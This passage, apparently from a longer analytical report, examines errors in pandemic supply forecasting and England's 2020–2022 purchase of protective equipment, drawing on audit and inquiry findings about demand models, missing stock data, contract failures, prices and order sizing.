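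### How the errors combine

An error in the number of patients multiplies an error in the calculator. Suppose a forecaster expects 1,000 intensive care patients and a planner uses the ratio of 0.54 ventilators per patient to order 540. The table shows how many patients would actually need a ventilator.

| | True ratio 0.40 | True ratio 0.54 | True ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 patients (forecast 50% too low) | 800 | 1,080 | 1,500 |
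| 1,000 patients (forecast correct) | 400 | 540 | 750 |
| 667 patients (forecast 50% too high) | 267 | 360 | 500 |

In the top right corner, 960 patients have no ventilator. In the bottom left, half the machines are unused, an error of about 100%. Dautel and colleagues thought the forecast and calculator together could produce an error that large. In the bottom right, the two errors nearly cancel, which makes the plan look accurate.

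Both errors are rarely at their worst together. If they are independent, and typical errors are by factors F₁ and F₂, the typical combined factor F is given by

(log F)² = (log F₁)² + (log F₂)².

If the patient forecast could be wrong by a factor of 2 and the ventilator ratio by a factor of 1.4, the combined factor is about 2.2. A perfect ratio would reduce it only to 2, so most of a ventilator buyer's uncertainty comes from the epidemic forecast. For gowns, if calculators differ five-fold, a middle estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 2.2 either way, which raises the combined factor to 2.9. A better count of gowns per patient would then help at least as much as a better epidemic model.

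In practice, the two errors are probably linked. When more patients arrive than expected, rationing can keep recorded use of supplies below what was needed, so a forecast that was much too low can look nearly right afterwards.

### Counting what one hospital uses

The CDC's burn rate calculator uses the stock and deliveries a hospital enters each day instead of a forecast. If the hospital had 5,000 gowns yesterday, received 1,000 and has 4,800 today, staff used 1,200. The tool divides the remaining stock by average daily use over the previous five days, so at a steady 1,200 a day the 4,800 gowns would last four days.

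This figure already reflects how staff at that hospital use supplies, including waste and reuse, but it is unreliable when use is growing. If use doubles every six days, a stock that would last 30 days at the current rate runs out after 13. The figure also understates demand when staff are rationing supplies, and a hospital can't use it to predict what will happen if the number of patients changes.

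Hospitals can avoid the last problem by measuring use per patient or per worker. For *Calculating an institutional personal protective equipment (PPE) burn rate*, Raja, Patolia and Baffoe-Bonnie (2020) had safety officers survey 158 workers over 14 shifts on a COVID-19 intensive care unit at a hospital in Roanoke, Virginia. They recorded masks used and masks sent for disinfection, which the CDC tool ignores. The paper's calculator assumes that staff numbers rise in proportion to patient numbers, which is doubtful in a surge. *Nursing Leadership During COVID-19* describes a similar check at the American military hospital in Landstuhl, Germany, where nurses logged every item used on their first COVID-19 patient. Use stayed consistent over the ten days, but one patient provides very little evidence.

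The same approach works for beds and ventilators. Epstein and Dexter (2020), in *A Predictive Model for Patient Census and Ventilator Requirements at Individual Hospitals*, objected that CHIME needs inputs a hospital doesn't know, such as its share of the region's patients. Their spreadsheet for a Miami hospital estimates how many current patients will remain up to a week later, and adds new patients by assuming daily admissions will equal the median of the last seven days. Based on the published British data they started with, a patient who has spent three days on a ventilator has an 87% chance of still needing it the next day and a 12% chance a week later.

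The average error seven days ahead was about six patients and two ventilators, or 0.9 patients and 0.3 ventilators per day of the forecast. Forecasts were too low while admissions rose and too high just after they levelled off. Even so, assuming no growth predicted admissions better than extending the recent trend did, because a few patients more or less can change the trend a lot at a single hospital. The test covered only one hospital, and it somewhat overstates the spreadsheet's accuracy because the researchers estimated lengths of stay from the same patients they then forecast.

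The better method depends mostly on delivery time. Suppose a hospital uses 400 gowns a day and is ordering for the week that begins in 14 days. Based on recent use, it would order 2,800. If use keeps doubling every six days, it will need about 21,700. If growth stops tomorrow, the larger order will be nearly eight times too big. A hospital whose supplier delivers in two days can wait to see whether use keeps growing, so simply tracking use will work better for it than any of the calculators above. National buyers such as England's, which had its own demand model, ordered from factories abroad and could not wait.

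When supplies take longer to arrive, the most defensible method is to multiply the hospital's own measured use per patient by several scenarios for patient numbers. The Ulm and Maryland calculators come close to this. Maryland's emergency agency used thousands of daily reports covering 6,500 patients, and projected needs only 14 days ahead. According to HIQA, the Ulm team also checked its calculator, which was based on use in April 2020, against the hospital's use in May. Most of the other calculators had less validation.

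## England's purchase of protective equipment, 2020 to 2022

Between February and July 2020, England's health department ordered 32 billion protective items, mostly gloves, masks and aprons, for £12.5 billion. In the same months it distributed 2.6 billion items to hospitals, care homes and other front-line organisations. Hallett found that governments across the UK spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment in all and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

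Overestimates from a demand model explain part of the waste. But the department also ordered about two years' supply at the estimated rate of demand, and paid roughly five times the normal price.

### How the department estimated demand

Officials had planned England's stockpile for an influenza pandemic. It was meant to last 15 weeks and protect hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. In March 2020 the department and the consultancy McKinsey began to estimate how much equipment England would need to manage COVID-19 for 90 days. The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that the estimate covered hospitals, primary and community care, and social care, and assumed that staff would follow official guidance on what to wear. The estimate worked broadly like the calculators that multiply patient contacts by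 items per contact.

Most hospital trusts recorded their stocks on spreadsheets, if at all, and no national body knew what the trusts held or how fast they used it. So the modellers used theoretical contacts and had no measured rate of use to calibrate against. The guidance also changed 30 times between 10 January and 31 July.

By 21 April the department had a version it considered more reliable. Its daily figures total about 44 million items (counting each glove separately), or 4 billion over 90 days. Its estimates were nine times those in the influenza plan for aprons and nearly five times for gloves. People without symptoms could pass on the virus, so staff needed protection with every patient.

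The Department of Health and Social Care used a reasonable worst-case scenario for the epidemic. In its closing submission to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the department explains that such a scenario takes a cautious value for every input, and that ministers wanted a target above the likely need. It also expected 10% of contracts with new suppliers to go unfulfilled and another 10% to bring goods unfit for use. A buyer who expects to lose a fifth of an order has to order 125 items to get 100 usable ones.

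In September 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care promised to have a stockpile of protective equipment equal to 120 days of reasonable worst-case demand by the end of November. Its *Stockpile of personal protective equipment (PPE) on 30 November 2020* (2021) explains that modellers started from the absolute worst case for use and adjusted it based on health and care services' past uptake. This simple form of calibration changed some estimates a great deal.

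| | Need per day, April estimate | Ordered by July 2020 | Days the order would last at that rate | Need per day, November estimate | Stock on 30 November as a share of 120-day demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 19.6 million | 13.9 billion | 710 | 30.8 million | 102% |
| Aprons | 16.5 million | 6.8 billion | 410 | 15.0 million | 144% |
| Face masks | 3.9 million | 7.9 billion | 2,020 | 5.8 million | 735% |
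| Eye protectors and visors | 2.9 million | 1.9 billion | 650 | 0.4 million | 1,562% |
| Gowns | 0.45 million | 0.76 billion | 1,670 | 0.46 million | 618% |
| Respirator masks | 0.4 million | 0.59 billion | 1,500 | 0.3 million | 153% |

The November figures for respirators cover only the most protective type, FFP3, while the orders include others.

The surplus varied widely by item. The department had barely enough gloves to meet its 120-day target, but seven times as many masks and 15 times as many eye protectors as the target required. At the average prices it paid in 2020, the masks, gowns and eye protectors beyond the 120-day demand had cost about £3.9 billion. Two months earlier, most of the items ordered by July had not yet reached its warehouses.

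### How far the model overestimated need

The National Audit Office calculated that the 32 billion items could last around five years at the rate the department distributed equipment between March and July 2020. That comparison exaggerates the model's error, because care providers bought most of their equipment from wholesalers and so received only 10% of their estimated need from the department in those months. Hospital trusts received 80% of theirs, so if they used everything they received and bought nothing else, the model overestimated their needs by about a quarter. The overestimate may have been smaller, since trusts also bought some equipment themselves and some ran short.

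A longer period gives a fairer test of the April estimate. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that it had distributed 19.8 billion items by the end of March 2022. Excluding the first 2.6 billion, that is about 28 million a day from August 2020, when far more care providers were getting free supplies through an online portal. The April estimate was about 1.6 times as high. Even this comparison is a little unfair, because the estimate was for a severe 90 days and the 28 million is an average over 20 months that included quiet periods.

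The 32 billion items were about three years' supply at 28 million a day. Overestimating daily need accounts for a factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of two comes from the length of time the orders covered, since 32 billion items would have lasted two years even at the April rate. The allowance for failed orders explains only a small part of this factor of two, because it justifies ordering only a quarter more than was needed.

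The 1.6 is harder to divide between the epidemic scenario and the assumed use per contact. The estimate for eye protectors fell by 85% between April and November, although both estimates assumed a severe epidemic. Most of that fall must therefore reflect a lower assumed use per contact, perhaps because staff were cleaning and reusing goggles and visors. The department found that use of FFP3 respirators rose and fell with COVID-19 cases, while use of gloves stayed steady. A milder epidemic would therefore have left respirators unused but made little difference to gloves, which were 43% of the items ordered.

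Low use is weak evidence of low need when supplies are short, as they were for gowns. Trusts received about 3 million gowns from the department between 20 March and 31 July, roughly 5% of the estimate for that period, but the department had hardly any to send in April. The November estimate was no lower than April's, so the modellers either judged that shortages had reduced use or never corrected the figure.

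### Buying without knowing what was in stock

Hallett attributes much of the excess to missing data. At first, the department and the company that ran the NHS's central supply service set their targets as if trusts held no protective equipment. This was the safest assumption, but it probably added little to the total. In 2019 the central service sold trusts about 208 million items a month, and judging by their total spending, trusts used around 500 million a month. Even if every trust had held three months' normal supply, that stock would have been less than 5% of what the department ordered.

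More seriously, buyers didn't know what was already on its way. One team bought from manufacturers in China, another from British factories and a third from new suppliers, while the central service continued to buy from its usual ones. Each tried to get as much as it could. They had no adequate system for coordinating their purchases, and the teams bidding for Chinese goods sometimes competed with each other. Buyers generally did not record delivery dates when they signed a contract, and a system for tracking shipments became available only in May. Buyers who couldn't see existing orders were likely to duplicate them, although no source gives a figure for how often this happened.

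The timing of the orders limits how much missing data can explain:

| Month in 2020 | Items ordered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | 0.7 billion | £0.1 billion |
| April | 2.8 billion | £3.3 billion |
| May | 11.1 billion | £3.7 billion |
| June | 13.7 billion | £3.8 billion |
| July | 3.7 billion | £1.6 billion |

By the end of May the department had ordered 11 months' supply at the April rate. It ordered more than half of the 32 billion items after that, although trusts had been reporting their stocks daily since 4 May, and from 12 June officials thought only FFP3 respirators were at significant risk of running short. Deals took weeks to complete, so some of the June orders must have begun in the confusion of April.

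The Department of Health and Social Care says that it bought to the target it had been set. Hallett, for the Inquiry, says that by June modelling had made clear that the buyers were on course to get significantly more than England needed. Both accounts could be true if buyers were still working to targets set in the spring. In that case the fault was a slow response to a revised forecast, which a better model alone would not have fixed.

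Hallett also concludes that modellers without reliable data erred on the side of caution and significantly overestimated need. A January 2021 Cabinet Office paper on errors in the estimates called the method "projection guessing".

### Unusable goods and the High Priority Lane

Some of the equipment could not be used for its intended purpose. The National Audit Office found two contracts, worth £214 million, for 75 million respirator masks that fastened with ear-loops instead of the head straps required by the official specification. By autumn 2020 the department had identified 195 million potentially unsuitable items of all kinds, a small share of what had arrived.

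Later checks found more problems. The Department of Health and Social Care lists 394 contracts that it awarded directly. Suppliers failed to meet 61 of them, or about 16%, which the department points out is below the 20% it had expected. But goods from another 42 contracts also stayed in the warehouse. Those suppliers had delivered what they promised, but the health service chose not to use the goods, they expired while on hold, or they were unusable for other reasons, such as a change in the specification. Together, the two groups make up 26% of the contracts, more than the department had expected.

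The failures were more common among suppliers who came through the High Priority Lane, a separate channel for offers referred by ministers, MPs and officials. The department had appealed publicly for help and received about 25,000 offers, far more than its staff could sort.

| | High Priority Lane | Other offers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers who made offers | about 430 | 15,194 |
| Share of suppliers who won a contract | 12% | 1% |
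| Contracts awarded | 117 | 277 |
| Original value | £4.2 billion | £4.4 billion |
| Share of contracts that suppliers failed to meet | 26% | 11% |

A single allowance of 20% was therefore too low for one group and nearly twice what the other needed. The department maintains that every offer went through the same checks and that the lane affected only how offers were first sorted. Hallett found no corruption by ministers or officials in the final awards, but found that some suppliers received favourable treatment, and recommends against using such a lane in future.

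The government estimated that it lost £256 million to fraud in buying protective equipment, according to the Irish Examiner's *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds*. That is less than 3% of the amount wasted.

### Price

At 2019 prices, the 32 billion items would have cost £2.5 billion instead of £12.5 billion. The price of a gown rose from £0.33 to £4.50, so gowns accounted for 27% of the spending despite being only 2% of the items. The Department of Health and Social Care reports a smaller rise in the market price of gowns, to about four times the earlier level by June 2020. Some of the difference may come from buying better gowns than before.

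High prices multiplied the cost of the surplus but did not cause it. At 2019 prices, the same mistakes about quantity and quality would have wasted roughly £2 billion.

Price also helps explain why the loss looks much larger in money than in items. By the end of March 2024 the department had distributed 27.1 billion of the 38.2 billion items it eventually bought, leaving 11.1 billion (29%) unused. At the average price paid in 2020, the unused items would have cost about £4.3 billion, but the UK government wrote off £9.9 billion. Either the unused items were much more expensive than average, as gowns were, or part of the loss came from stock that lost value before the department distributed it. Probably both are true, so the £9.9 billion is not simply the cost of unused items.

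The other three nations of the UK bought in the same world market and appear to have lost far less. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland together spent about £1.25 billion on protective equipment, and the write-offs that Hallett lists for them total about £36 million, or 3%. Northern Ireland had a further £43 million of stock at risk of expiring. Hallett warns that the figures are hard to compare because the nations collected them differently. The smaller nations could also ask England for help when they ran short, so they needed a smaller safety margin. But the size of the gap suggests that world prices alone did not make England's loss unavoidable. Northern Ireland's central buyer could see stock levels on hospital wards from the start.

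### The case for ordering too much

The department defends its approach, arguing that a surplus of protective equipment was far preferable to a shortage, which would also have delayed the end of the first lockdown. Hallett agrees that too much was better than too little. On 21 March, the official who led one of the buying teams was told to "buy as much PPE as we possibly could because people were dying".

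The earlier ventilator example, in which the government should stop ordering at a 7% chance of use, follows a general rule. If a missing item costs M and a spare one costs S, the buyer should stop when the chance that demand exceeds the order falls to

S / (M + S).

If a missing item costs nine times as much as a spare one, the order should meet demand in 90% of outcomes, leaving a 1 in 10 chance of running out. This ratio applies to a gown that costs £4.50 and is worth £45 to a hospital that needs it, because going without the gown loses £40.50 after deducting the price saved. At the 2019 price of £0.33, buyers should keep ordering until the chance that anyone will need the next gown is below 1%. A price rise therefore justifies a somewhat higher risk of running out, but an instruction to buy as much as possible does not allow for this.

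A worst case built from cautious inputs can have far less than a 10% chance of being exceeded. Suppose demand is the product of four uncertain and independent quantities, such as the number of patients, contacts per patient, items per contact and the length of the epidemic. If all four are equally uncertain (on a logarithmic scale) and a modeller sets each at a level it has only a 10% chance of exceeding, demand has about a 0.5% chance of exceeding the result. Ordering that much makes sense only if being one item short is about 190 times as bad as having one to spare. That might be true of respirators in an intensive care unit, but it is clearly not true of the seven-hundredth day's supply of gloves.

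The right order size also depends on how long the order has to last before another can arrive. The next table uses the nine-to-one rule and adds a quarter for failed orders. The middle column applies if the April estimate was a middle estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so that covering 90% of outcomes takes 2.4 times as much. The last column applies if the estimate was already high enough to cover 90% of outcomes.

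| Period to cover | Order if April's was a middle estimate | Order if April's was already a high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 12 billion | 5 billion |
| 180 days | 24 billion | 10 billion |
| 365 days | 49 billion | 20 billion |

The 32 billion items would cover about eight months on the first reading and 19 months on the second. Eight months' supply is a defensible precaution when factories are far away and governments are blocking exports. But the second reading is closer to the truth, because the April estimate assumed both a worst-case epidemic and full compliance with the guidance, and turned out well above later use.

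Deliveries were slow. By 29 September only 21% of the 32 billion items had reached the department's warehouses, and another 16% were elsewhere in the UK. A buyer in April could reasonably have planned to cover six months, which would take 10 billion items (last column). The department passed that total during May. By June it had new stock data and less urgency, so it could have reconsidered how much it needed and ordered less or asked for options to cancel.

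The department replies that it would probably have used everything, and bought more, if vaccines had taken longer. This holds only for the total. If front-line bodies had continued to receive 28 million items a day, all 38.2 billion would have gone by early 2024, mostly within the usual five-year shelf life. But the gowns ordered by July 2020 would have lasted four and a half years even at the November worst-case rate, and many would probably have expired before they were used.

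### Why large orders did not prevent early shortages

The nine-to-one rule assumes that the goods arrive before anyone needs them, which did not happen in April 2020. The department did not sign its first contract with a new supplier until 22 March, and the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital peaked between 6 and 15 April. New suppliers delivered 55 million items in April, just over one day's estimated need. New and usual suppliers together delivered 973 million items in April and May, 36% of the estimated need for those two months.

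At one point in late April the department held 13,700 gowns, enough for about 43 minutes at the estimated need of 454,500 a day. The department says it never completely ran out of any item centrally, but at least 30% of the care workers, doctors and nurses who answered surveys in April and May reported having too little protective equipment. The National Audit Office notes that the surveys may not represent the whole workforce. Employers reported 126 deaths and 8,152 cases of COVID-19 among health and care workers as linked to exposure at work, though the auditors could not establish whether poor protection contributed.

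Doubling the orders in April would not have helped these workers, because the extra goods would have arrived in the summer or later. Only equipment already in the country could have helped them. None of the eight emergency contracts meant to top up the pandemic stockpile delivered the agreed amount. The stockpile held no gowns in January 2020. In June 2019 the government's advisers had recommended buying 20 million, but officials did not start the purchase until February 2020.

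At the 2019 price, 20 million gowns would have cost about £7 million plus storage, and lasted England 44 days at the rate of use estimated in April. The department instead spent £3.4 billion on gowns between February and July 2020. The argument that a shortage is far worse than a surplus is therefore strongest before an epidemic, when equipment is cheap and there is time to deliver it.

Hallett recommends that the UK's governments keep at least three months' supply for the whole health and care system and, within three years, have systems that share stock levels and rates of use in real time. In September 2025 England's stockpile was still below its target.
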